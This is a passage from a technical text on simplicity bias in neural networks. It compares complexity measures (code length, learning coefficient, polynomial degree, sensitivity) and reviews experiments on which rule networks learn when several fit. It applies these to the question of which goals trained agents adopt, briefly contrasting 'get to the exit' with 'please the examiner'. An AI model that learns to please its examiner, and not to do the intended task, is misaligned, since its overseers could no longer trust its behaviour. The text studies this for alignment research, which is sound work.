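The measures disagree even for three tiny goals. Formula length and degree rank "the first is on" as the simplest. Phrase count and average sensitivity rank "all three are on" as the simplest, because its answer is almost always no. Degree gives "all three are on" and parity the same value, while average sensitivity ranks parity as the most complex of the three. An experimenter could therefore report that an agent chose the simpler of two goals, or the more complex one, depending on the measure.

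### Code length for a particular learner

Another approach drops the search for a neutral language and uses the network itself as the code. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs and an identical untrained network, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time. Before each one, both train the network on all the labels sent so far, and the sender then needs only enough bits to correct the network's prediction. The total is the prequential code length:

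$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ examples. In this invented example, each column shows the probability that a network gives to the correct label as it learns one rule.

| Example | Rule A: probability | Bits | Rule B: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
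| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Rule A takes about 1.6 bits in total and rule B about 3.7. If each extra bit halved the prior probability, the difference of 2.1 bits would correspond to odds of about 4 to 1 in favor of rule A.

Noise complicates the sum. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, even a network that has learned the rule perfectly pays about 0.47 bits per example, or 469 bits over 1,000 examples, and none of that is complexity of the rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, therefore subtract what the fully trained network $p_N$ would have paid on the same labels:

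$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

They note that $N$ must be large enough for training to converge. Otherwise, a network that never learns the rule is still guessing at the end of training, so the two terms cancel and the hardest rule wrongly gets a length near zero.

A rule's description length depends on the network learning it as well as on the rule. In one of the tasks that Kharitonov and Chaabouni used, a network is trained on a single example, which maps 40 copies of one symbol to 40 copies of another. The network could learn either to count the input symbols or always to output 40. For one recurrent network, the description length was 0.01 nats for counting and 97.51 nats for the constant answer (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a convolutional network, it was more than 592 nats for counting and less than 1.4 for the constant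 answer. The description length also depends on the order in which the labels arrive, so they averaged it over many random seeds.

The exact calculation requires a lot of computation because the network must be retrained for every new example. Marty and colleagues retrained only at exponentially spaced dataset sizes, and the computation required still limited them to small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images. The formula is also harder to apply to agents, because it requires labels and reinforcement learning provides only rewards. In the room with two objects, an experimenter could use the object an agent with that goal would choose as the label, but a long task in a maze has no obvious equivalent.

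### Volume in parameter space

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a measure of complexity that depends on the network but not on how fast it learns. Each possible setting of the network's weights is a point in a space, and a rule is simpler if it occupies a larger region of that space. Many nearby settings in a large region compute almost the same thing, so a rough description of the weights is enough to specify the rule, whereas a tiny region requires weights given to many decimal places.

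Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a code. They give a rule the length $\log\,[\mathrm{Vol}(W)/V(\epsilon)]$, where $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of weight settings whose predictions are within an error $\epsilon$ of the rule's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and its value around one particular trained network is the local learning coefficient. The number $m$ adds only a smaller correction. With $n$ training examples, the rule takes about $\lambda \log_2 n$ bits to describe.

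In a model with two weights, $\lambda = 1$ if neither is redundant and $\lambda = 1/2$ if one has no effect on the output. A more intricate kind of redundancy can lower it to $1/4$. The complexity of these models is roughly 10, 5 and 2.5 bits with 1,024 examples, and 20, 10 and 5 bits with about a million. The difference in complexity between two rules therefore grows with the amount of data, whereas the difference in their program lengths stays the same.

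$\lambda$ depends on how well a program tolerates errors as well as on its length. Suppose the weights encode a program for a simulated computer, and one weight sets the probability $\epsilon$ that the computer misreads a particular bit of the code each time it reads it. If a single misreading can spoil the answer, the error grows as $\epsilon^2$ and that bit contributes $1/2$ to $\lambda$. If the program still gives the right answer after any $s$ misreadings of the bit, the error grows no faster than $\epsilon^{s+2}$ for small $\epsilon$ and the bit contributes at most $1/(s+2)$. For an error tolerance of 0.0001, an unprotected bit allows a misreading rate of about 1%, while a bit protected against two misreadings allows about 10%. Two programs of equal length can therefore occupy very different volumes. In theory, Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they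 fit the data, favours the program that corrects its errors, for example by running several times and taking a majority vote. It is not known whether gradient descent has the same preference.

For a real network, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient by letting the weights wander near their trained values $w^*$ and recording how much the average loss $L_n$ rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\,\big],$$

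where $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. Urdshals and colleagues checked such estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the fineness of the grid that a model needed increased linearly with its estimated coefficient ($R^2 = 0.98$). This is good evidence that the estimates track compressibility, but the authors also report that they are sensitive to the estimator's settings and probably differ from the true values.

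The main shortcoming of $\lambda$ for questions about goals is that it describes a whole network. In a maze agent, most of it may come from the parts that detect walls and plan a route. An experimenter could train a separate agent on each goal and compare their coefficients, hoping that the contribution of the shared skills cancels out. But a goal that needs less planning would then also look simpler, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the difference came from the goal or the planning.

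### Parity of many attributes

The measures disagree sharply on how complex the parity of many attributes is. The shortest program for it is a loop that flips a bit for each attribute that is on. Going from 20 attributes to 1,000 lengthens the program only by the extra digits needed to write the larger number.

A small network can also compute parity exactly. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) notes that one hidden layer with $k+1$ units is enough, because the answer depends only on how many of the $k$ relevant attributes are on. When those attributes are an unknown subset of $d$, a textbook method for solving linear equations needs only a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ to identify them.

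Gradient descent does far worse. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for such a network, with standard random starting weights and a little random noise in each step, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to make any meaningful progress. At almost every setting of the weights, the parity answer has almost no correlation with what any single unit computes, so the gradient is exponentially small and the noise sends the weights on a random walk. With the noise scale set to 1 and one more unit than attributes, the theorem applies only above roughly 1,200 attributes, so it does not cover the illustrative room, which has seven.

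*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture, proved under certain assumptions, that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of $d^{k-1}$ steps to learn a parity of $k$ attributes out of $d$, for $k$ of at least 2. With $d = 30$, that is about 900 steps for $k = 3$ and about 729 million for $k = 7$, up to a constant factor. In a code that lists the attributes, using 5 bits for each name, the description of the second goal is 20 bits longer than that of the first. The difficulty also depends on what the network can already compute. The paper observes that giving the network one useful intermediate result can turn a parity of three bits into a parity of two, which is much easier to learn.

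Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, locate the obstacle in a simplified model, a tree of $n-1$ small multiplying units that computes the parity of $n$ inputs. They show that, under a condition on the size of the weights, the model has no false optimum where training could get stuck for good. But the loss is almost perfectly flat around a half-learned solution. A step of size $r$ changes the loss by at most on the order of $r^{n/2}$, so with 20 inputs a step of 0.1 reduces it by at most about one part in ten billion.

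Parameter volume doesn't capture this obstacle, because it measures how much of parameter space a solution occupies rather than how easily training finds it. The tree has $n-1$ units with eight weights each, and $\lambda$ is never more than half the number of weights, so for parity it is at most $4(n-1)$. Parity's complexity by this measure therefore grows at most linearly with $n$, while the time training takes to find it grows far faster.

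Someone who used program length to predict what a network learns would therefore expect the parity of 1,000 attributes to be easier than many rules that a network learns in minutes. This refutes the general claim that a short program makes a rule easy for gradient descent to find. It doesn't refute every simplicity argument, since parity is an extreme case that theorists chose for its difficulty. Sensitivity would have indicated that parity is hard to learn, and so would prequential code length, provided the experimenter did not subtract the final loss of a network that had never learned the rule.

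### The circularity objection

Prequential code length performs well here because it directly measures how much data a network needs to learn something. This also risks making explanations based on it circular. If "simple" means "quickly learned by this network", then "the network prefers simple rules" comes close to meaning "the network learns what it learns quickly". Saying that an agent went to the green arrow because the arrow was simple would then add nothing to the observation that it went there.

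A version of the problem affects every code. Suppose someone trained many agents and found that a fraction $P(g)$ of them ended up with goal $g$. They could then define the length of each goal as $-\log_2 P(g)$. These lengths satisfy the Kraft condition, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, exactly as the simplicity argument assumes. But the same construction would work for a learner that favoured the most complicated goals. The claim that simpler goals are more likely is therefore informative only if the lengths are set independently of the outcomes they are meant to predict.

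Kharitonov and Chaabouni's code length does not meet this requirement, and they did not intend it to. They transmit the ambiguous training data first, then the candidate rule's answers to the held-out inputs. If they send all those answers in one block, the code length is the trained network's prediction error on them. This makes it a sensitive measure of which rule a network prefers, but it can't explain that preference.

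Marty and colleagues measure the complexity of each rule separately. For each feature that could predict the label, they build a dataset in which everything else is randomly shuffled, and they measure the code length of the rule based on that feature. They combine these lengths with how well each rule fits the original data to predict which rule a network will use when all the features are present. In experiments where the simpler rule fits less well, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976.

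The amount of data a network needs to learn each rule separately can be used to predict which rule it will learn when both fit the training data. This prediction isn't circular, because the separate measurements might not determine the outcome. Learning one feature could remove the error that would have taught the network the other, or the network could blend the two, as Marty and colleagues observed near the switching points. But the prediction succeeds as a claim about how much data a given network needs to learn each rule, and it would have succeeded equally well without describing either rule as simpler.

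To support the original claim, a length fixed in advance, in a language that doesn't mention the network, would have to predict the code lengths that rules have in isolation. A small experiment could test this by training networks separately on parity and on "all $k$ are on", which have nearly the same length in a list of attributes, and comparing their prequential code lengths. If parity had a much longer code length, the attribute list would be the wrong code for that network. The unsigned page of the early-stage *Simplicity-Bias Research Project* similarly distinguishes how hard a feature is to state in terms of the input from how hard it is for a network to build machinery that detects and uses it.

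### Goals stated in words

The number of words in a goal's English description doesn't show how complex the goal is for a maze agent. "Reach the arrow" and "reach the end" are equally long, but English has a short word for the end of a maze because people have solved mazes before. An agent that receives coloured pixels has no such word at the start of training. Hubinger's hypothesis is more careful than a word count because it specifies the language of the description, which is the model's input data. It is still informal, and an arrow that is a patch of green in one image format may be a complicated pattern in another.

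The simplicity argument is weakest in its arithmetic, which assumes that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's probability. No one has shown this for any network, whether the description is in English, Python or a list of attributes. If description lengths can differ by hundreds of bits between reasonable languages, as Kolmogorov supposed, then a goal that is ten bits shorter than another in one language may be longer in a different language.

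Some comparisons depend less on the choice of description language. A rule that fits in a few hundred bits is shorter than a memorized list of 10,000 unrelated answers in any language that an experimenter would seriously consider. Adding another arbitrary condition to a goal will also usually lengthen it in any language, so "touch the striped object, except when it is small and round" should be longer than "touch the striped object". These comparisons are within one family of goals built from the same parts, so a change of language tends to affect both sides alike. "Get to the exit" and "please the examiner" share few parts, so the choice of language can decide which is simpler.

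The safest pairs of goals for an experiment are those that several measures rank in the same order. For example, formula length, degree and sensitivity all rank a single attribute as simpler than the parity of several. Pairs that the measures rank differently can be used to compare the measures. The parity of three attributes has a shorter description than "all seven are on" if each goal is described by listing its attributes, but it has a higher average sensitivity. Agents' choices between these two goals are therefore evidence about which measure, if either, describes their bias.

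## Which rule do small networks learn when several fit the data equally well?

For some kinds of rule, almost every network tested learns the one that is simpler by most measures. For other kinds, two networks trained on the same examples reliably learn different rules, so no single ranking by simplicity can predict what both will learn. Most of this evidence comes from supervised experiments published between 2020 and 2024, on networks that are small by 2026 standards.

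### Features that differ in complexity

The strongest evidence that networks learn the simpler rule comes from datasets in which each candidate rule uses a different feature of the input. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used inputs of 50 numbers, each of which was a feature. On one feature, a single threshold at zero separated the two labels. On each of the other 49, the labels alternated across five bands, or "slabs", so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 features was enough to predict every label.

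To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled only those features' values among the test examples. Shuffling the one-threshold feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling the other 49 features together changed neither its answers nor its confidence in them. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. They also relied on the simplest feature when it had five slabs and the others had seven, so the preference was not just for a single threshold.

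After Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Four standard image networks showed the same pattern on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero appeared above every car and a one above every truck. They relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

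Increasing the number of complex features made no difference either. Wide fully connected networks still used only the single simple feature when there were 249 complex ones. If the full-strength prior described training, each complex feature would have a chance of being learned, and together the 249 would cut the odds in favour of the simple feature by a factor of 249, or about 8 bits. Either the bias is much stronger than 8 bits here, or it doesn't work by adding up the chances of the complex features.

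A theorem in the same paper makes the second possibility plausible. For data with one single-threshold feature, one three-slab feature and otherwise only noise, Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer reaches a low error within a fixed number of steps. By then the weights on the simple feature have grown, while those on the slab feature have hardly changed. The network may therefore rely on the simple feature because it learns that feature first, which leaves little error for any other feature to correct. The number of thresholds and the learning time probably rise together in all of these datasets, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters.

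These results also depend on researchers having put the features into the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define one and show simplicity bias in networks with one hidden layer.

Scimeca and colleagues used coloured shapes, which are closer to natural images. Colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well, and all three architectures relied on colour in almost every case. One of them, a 20-layer image network called ResNet20, also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead. They ran each experiment ten times. Even if all ten runs favoured colour, that would only show with 95% confidence that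 fewer than about 26% of runs would favour something else.

To explain the order, they measured how complex each cue was on its own. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of parameters to predict one cue at a time, and looked for the smallest version with a training error below 1%. The smallest version had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weren't enough. This is the same order in which ResNet20 used the cues. Four cues have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time.

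That is moderate evidence that networks prefer less complex cues, though colour is also the most salient cue, since every lit pixel shows it. The parameter counts can't be treated as bits of complexity. If each extra parameter halved a cue's probability, the difference of 3,400 parameters between colour and size would have made it practically impossible for networks to use size. Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that relied on a particular cue, disturbed their weights, retrained them, and recorded how large a disturbance made them switch cues. Reliance on shape survived larger disturbances than reliance on size, which fits less well with the other evidence because networks used size more.

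### Rules for sequences

The rules that Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared have no such obvious order. They trained networks that read one string of symbols and write another. One was a Transformer and one a convolutional network (CNN), which combines a few neighbouring symbols at a time. The other two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. One of the LSTMs also had attention, which lets a network look back at individual symbols of the input. All four were tiny, mostly with a single layer on each side. There were four tasks:

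- **Count or constant.** One example maps a row of *a*s to an equally long row of *b*s, and the network can match the length of new inputs or repeat the output it learned.
- **Add or double.** One example maps, say, 10 copies of *a* to 20 of *b*. The network can then double the length, add 10, or always write 20.
- **Middle or fifth.** Four examples resemble *aaaabaaaa*, for which the answer is *b*. The answer is both the middle symbol and the fifth. In *aabaa* the middle symbol is *b* and the fifth is *a*.
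- **Triple or single.** The network learns a translation for each of 40 symbols. For 6, 24 or 36 of them it also learns that "thrice" before the symbol means writing the translation three times. The test puts "thrice" before the remaining symbols, and the network can write three copies or one.

The table shows the percentage of 100 runs in which a network followed a rule without error on every test input.

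| Training data | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 10 symbols | neither | constant 20 | constant, over 90 | constant, over 90 |
| 40 → 40 symbols | count 100 | count 99 | constant, over 90 | constant, over 90 |
| 10 → 20 symbols | add 95, double 1 | add 40, double 28, constant 18 | constant 100 | constant 100 |
| 20 → 40 symbols | double 94 | double 98 | constant 100 | constant 100 |
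| Middle or fifth | middle 5 | middle 30 | middle 69 | fifth 100 |
| "Thrice" with 36 symbols | neither | neither | single 82 | triple 75 |

A network trained on one example can fit it perfectly by always giving the same answer. LSTMs learned to count instead, but only if the example was long. In a similar task, the output was three times as long as the input. After training on an example that mapped 10 symbols to 30, the LSTM without attention learned to double the input length and add 10 in 92% of runs. After one that mapped 20 to 60, it tripled the length in 78%. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that these networks avoid adding very large numbers.

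Description length accounts poorly for this change. "Always write 40" takes about two more bits to state than "always write 10", while "match the length" takes the same number in both cases. Under the full-strength prior, the longer example should raise the odds in favour of counting about fourfold. The LSTM with attention went from 20 runs that learned the constant and none that learned to count, to 99 that learned to count and none that learned the constant. A fourfold change in the odds could not plausibly produce so large a shift. In a language that writes numbers as rows of strokes, "always write 40" would take 30 more bits than "always write 10", which would fit the LSTMs' results much better. But that language would predict a similar shift in the Transformer and the CNN, and they learned the constant at every length.

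Counting perfect runs misses weaker preferences, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured prequential code length, which is shorter for the rule a network prefers. After the example of length 10, the LSTM without attention never followed either rule perfectly, but its code length was 49 nats for the constant and 88 for counting. In the "thrice" task, the CNN favoured single copies after 6 examples (30 nats against 132) and triple copies after 24 (14 against 85). More examples of tripling made it more likely to triple symbols it had not seen tripled.

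The middle-or-fifth task creates the most direct problem for a single ranking by simplicity. All 100 CNNs learned "the fifth symbol", while the Transformer favoured "the middle symbol". If every network favours the rule with the shorter description, no single language can account for both results, because each rule would have to be shorter than the other. The CNNs may have differed because they learned a separate code for each position in the input, which makes "fifth" easy to express.

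Description length may still have an effect, because in the formula for the log odds, $a\Delta + s$, the advantage $s$ can differ between architectures and can outweigh a small complexity gap. Another possible explanation is that each architecture has its own description language, in which the rule it tends to learn is the short one. That is consistent with the results, but it can't be used to predict which rule a new architecture will learn until its language is known.

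The preferences were fairly stable within an architecture. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers and the sizes of the hidden and embedding layers, and the preferred rule changed in 3 of 136 settings. In one, a Transformer with larger embeddings came to favour tripling. Some preferences weakened a great deal without reversing. The LSTM without attention counted in all runs with one layer, but in only 6% with ten.

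### Order of words or structure of the sentence

Linguists have an older version of the middle-or-fifth task. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. This fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. The rules differ on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

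Experiments have given conflicting results on which rule networks learn. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports that Transformers have a strong bias towards the linear rule, whereas Kharitonov and Chaabouni's Transformers had leaned towards the hierarchical rule on their nested strings. Earlier work had also found that LSTMs generalize linearly. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference from their own LSTM results to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They switched off half the units, compared with a tenth in the earlier study. Their own runs without dropout only partly support this explanation, because the LSTMs in those runs had no significant bias towards either rule.

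*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the training objective also affects which rule a network learns. The studies with linear results had trained networks to produce an output from an input, while a 2023 study that found hierarchical generalization had used language modelling, in which a network predicts every word from the words before it. That study had also continued training long after the network got every training example right. Ahuja and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch with five objectives on five tasks, including English and German questions, passives and verb agreement. Most of the tasks had 100,000 training examples, half of which required only copying a sentence. Language modelling was the only objective that consistently led to the hierarchical rule.

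The closest comparison is with prefix language modelling, an objective used with the same kind of network. In the paper's example, a statement and its question total 21 tokens (words and marks). Language modelling trains the network to predict all 21, while prefix language modelling trains it to predict only the 10 in the question. The sentence pairs and the lengths of the rules for forming questions are the same under both objectives. At least for questions, the difference may arise because predicting the statement teaches the network something about phrase structure. To predict whether "do" or "does" comes after a relative clause, the network has to keep track of the subject. The examples would then be less ambiguous about how sentences are built than about how to form a question.

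The trained networks contained both rules. Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads, the components through which a Transformer relates words to each other, and found smaller networks inside the trained one that followed the hierarchical rule and others that followed the linear rule. Both kinds persisted throughout training, even when the whole network's behaviour was close to one of the rules. Adding examples that only the hierarchical rule fits made the competing subnetworks disappear. Testing the whole network on examples where the rules differ therefore shows which rule governs its output, but can miss another rule that part of the network still follows.

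Ahuja and colleagues also compared descriptions that don't mention the network, which is the kind of independent test that the circularity objection calls for. For the verb-agreement task, they wrote hierarchical grammars, which build phrases inside phrases, and regular grammars, which generate a sentence from left to right and follow the linear rule. They scored each grammar $G$ on the data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

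$$-\log_2 P(G \mid D) = -\log_2 P(G) - \log_2 P(D \mid G) + \text{constant}.$$

On the right, the first term is the length of the grammar in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the sentences using the grammar. The grammar with the lowest total is the best explanation. Transformers trained as language models tended to generalize hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar had the lower total, but not in a case where a regular grammar had the lower total.

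This supports a form of the simplicity argument, with two qualifications. First, fit can easily outweigh length in such a score. With 50,000 sentences, a grammar that saves a thousandth of a bit per sentence can be 50 bits longer and still tie, and the two grammars may fit the data unequally even when the two rules agree on every verb. Second, the result depends on what the description covers. The prediction was correct when the description covered the whole language. But Ahuja and colleagues call "move the first auxiliary" a much simpler explanation than the hierarchical rule, so a researcher who compared only those two rules would have made the wrong prediction for language models.

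### Rules of low degree

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied how networks learn yes-or-no rules. They wrote each input as $+1$ or $-1$ and withheld particular combinations of inputs from training. They found that several kinds of network learn the polynomial that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on its high-degree terms.

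Take the product $x_0x_1$, which is the parity of two inputs, and leave out every case where both are $-1$:

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Parity, $x_0x_1$ | Lower-degree rival, $x_0+x_1-1$ | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | no |

The rival has degree 1, and parity has degree 2. Every function of these two inputs that fits the training cases is a mixture of them,

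$$(1-\alpha)(x_0+x_1-1) + \alpha\,x_0x_1,$$

which gives $-3+4\alpha$ in the missing case. Abbe and colleagues embedded the task in 15 inputs, 13 of them irrelevant, and trained each network ten times. A Transformer that could attend to all positions learned a function with $\alpha$ close to 0.

The network's output in the missing case was therefore close to $-3$, which no yes-or-no rule would give. An experimenter who looked only at the sign would conclude that the network had learned "both are on", the rule with $\alpha = 1/2$. But that rule has degree 2, the same as parity, so degree would not explain why the network chose it over parity. The low-degree account works here because the network could output any number.

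Abbe and colleagues prove that this happens in a random features model, a simplified network whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights. It happens because gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. With $d$ inputs, a term that multiplies $k$ of them together needs squared weights that total at least on the order of $d^k$, so each additional input in the product multiplies that minimum by roughly $d$. This explanation is based on the size of the weights, not on description length. It also depends on the type of unit, since terms of degree 1 have no advantage over terms of degree 2 if the units square their input.

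The complexity gap doesn't explain all of the variation in the strength of the bias. In one task, the target was the product of four inputs, one of which was always $+1$ in training, so the product of the other three fitted equally well. With only those four inputs, the Transformer came close to learning the four-way product. When Abbe and colleagues added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the three-way product, even though the added inputs didn't change the relative length of the two rules.

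Many language models use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. With causal attention and no explicit information about position, the low-degree bias largely disappeared for two of eight placements of the relevant inputs, where $\alpha$ was 0.55 and 0.47. For the other six, $\alpha$ was at most 0.15. Restoring the position information lowered the highest $\alpha$ to 0.17. Fully connected networks had a weaker bias than the Transformer with full attention and learned more of a mixture of rules.

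Low degree and short description often coincide, but parity on many inputs separates them. Let $n$ be the number of inputs that are $-1$. Parity is then $(-1)^n$, which takes only a short program. Suppose training includes only inputs with at most $r$ values of $-1$. By expanding $(1-2)^n$ and stopping after the term for $r$, one gets a function that agrees with parity on all the training inputs and has degree at most $r$:

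$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}(-2)^i.$$

For $r = 1$ this is $1 - 2n$, which is correct for $n = 0$ and $n = 1$ but gives $-3$ for $n = 2$, where parity is $1$. For larger $r$ it takes a longer program than parity does. As Abbe and colleagues lowered the limit on the number of $-1$s in an experiment with 15 inputs, a fully connected network learned less of the parity term and more of the low-degree terms. So degree predicts the direction of the bias in this case, and program length predicts the wrong one. The researchers call the low-degree bias a form of Occam's razor, but they think a preference for short descriptions would often serve reasoning tasks better, and they suggest training methods that might encourage one.

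They also used the bias to make parity easier to learn. They trained a network on inputs with few $-1$s and gradually allowed more, so that each stage required terms of only slightly higher degree. The network learned the parity of 30 inputs this way, but the same network failed to learn it from as many as 100,000 examples when they came in no particular order.

### Sampling every rule at once

All of these experiments compare a few hand-picked rules. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) instead considered every possible rule on seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible rules, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and, without any training, recorded which rule the network computed each time. The share of draws that compute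 a rule estimates its prior probability. They measured each rule's complexity with a version of Lempel–Ziv compression.

With ordinary random weights, a rule's probability fell exponentially with its complexity. It roughly halved with each additional bit, while the number of rules roughly doubled, so the draws were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. This corresponds to a slope $a$ of about 1 in the formula for the log odds. The measured pattern resembles the halving assumption, but it applies to complete input-output rules rather than goals, and to untrained networks.

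Training gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 combinations, which leaves $2^{64}$ rules that fit, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target rule. The rule it learned most often was typically simpler than the one that generated the labels. They also predicted the outcome from the prior and the data alone, and the prediction captured the main trends. This partly answers the worry that results about random weights may not apply to trained ones, at least for networks of this size.

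Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias towards simple rules in a network with tanh units. They kept the architecture the same but increased the spread of the starting weights eightfold, which makes the prior fall less steeply with complexity. The network then typically learned rules more complex than the target, and made many more errors on unseen inputs when the target was simple. Both versions did badly on very complex targets. With ReLU units, which are more common in practice, changing the spread had almost no effect on the prior. How strongly a network favours simple rules therefore depends on the type of unit and the scale of the starting weights.

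Even the network with the weaker bias strongly favoured each simple rule over each complex one. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest rules were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average rule. Complex rules are so much more numerous, however, that the network was still more likely to compute a complex rule than a simple one. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and two levels of complexity are 100 bits apart. A particular simple rule is then $2^{80}$ times as probable as a particular complex one, but there are about $2^{100}$ times as many rules at the complex level. The network is therefore about $2^{20}$, or a million, times as likely to compute a rule at the complex level as one at the simple level.

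An experiment with two candidate rules would find that such a network overwhelmingly prefers the simple one, even though the network would almost always learn a complex rule if every rule fitted the data. The simplicity argument supports its conclusion, that the learned goal is probably simple, only if the slope is close to 1 or higher across all the goals that fit.

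## What happens when the simpler rule fits the data less well?

In most of the experiments so far, both candidate rules fitted the training data perfectly. Ordinary training data usually include a few examples on which the simpler rule gives the wrong answer, so the more complex rule fits better but takes longer to describe. Two-part coding measures both fit and description length in bits, and it predicts how many examples a learner needs before it learns the more complex rule.

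### The switching point

Prequential coding transmits only labels. In two-part coding, the sender first transmits a rule $p$, and then the corrections that the receiver needs where the rule predicts badly. For $N$ examples, the expected total is

$$J(p, N) = L(p) + N\,[H + \varepsilon(p)],$$

where $L(p)$ is the rule's description length, $H$ is the cost per label of randomness that no rule could predict, and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the excess loss, meaning the further bits per label that $p$ costs because it predicts worse than the best possible rule. For a simple rule $A$ and a complex rule $B$, the term $H$ cancels, and $B$ becomes the cheaper choice once $N$ exceeds

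$$N^* = \frac{L(B) - L(A)}{\varepsilon(A) - \varepsilon(B)}.$$

If $B$ takes 400 more bits to describe than $A$ but saves 0.05 bits per example, $B$ gives the shorter total description after $400/0.05 = 8{,}000$ examples. After 4,000 examples, $B$ has saved only 200 bits, so the total with $A$ is still 200 bits shorter.

If $B$ is always right and $A$ is wrong on a random share $r$ of the examples, encoding the labels with $A$ takes an extra $-r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$ bits per label. This cancels the 0.05-bit saving when $A$ is wrong on only about one example in 180. The table keeps the 400-bit gap and varies $r$.

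| Share of examples that $A$ gets wrong | Bits saved per example by $B$ | Switch at | Counterexamples by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 850 examples | 85 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 0.56% | 0.05 | 8,000 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 35,000 | 35 |
| 0% | 0 | never | 0 |

Rare counterexamples delay the switch, but it then takes fewer of them, because a rare exception costs more bits to point out.

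The last row shows ambiguous training data, which both rules fit equally well. The denominator is zero, so $A$ keeps its 400-bit advantage whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. Only data on which the rules disagree can force a switch, such as the distinguishing levels that some researchers mix into an agent's training.

The same reasoning adds a term to the formula for the log odds between two rules:

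$$\log_2\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = a\,\Delta + s - N\,[\varepsilon(A) - \varepsilon(B)].$$

The first two terms, for simplicity bias and for advantages unrelated to length, are unchanged. Two-part coding assumes $a = 1$ and $s = 0$. With the new term, an experimenter could measure a gap that is too large to estimate from 100 runs alone. They would add counterexamples until half the runs follow $B$, then calculate $a\Delta + s$ from the number of bits needed. This method assumes that training gives full weight to each bit of fit, which may not be true.

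The formula also predicts a sharp switch from $A$ to $B$. In the case where the switch comes at 8,000 examples, the odds are 8 to 1 for $A$ at 7,940 examples and 8 to 1 for $B$ at 8,060.

### Digits with three cues

Marty and colleagues tested the two-part account on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to decide whether each digit was at least five, and an image could contain three kinds of clue:

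- **Shape.** The digit itself determines the label, except where the researchers flipped the label at random.
- **Colour.** The images belong to two groups. In one, red goes with "five or more" and green with "less than five", and in the other the colours are reversed. If 75% of the images are in the first group, colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time.
- **Watermark.** A column of 32 black or white pixels on the right edge comes from a bank of random patterns, with a separate bank for each group. A network that memorizes both banks can work out an image's group and then infer the label from the colour.

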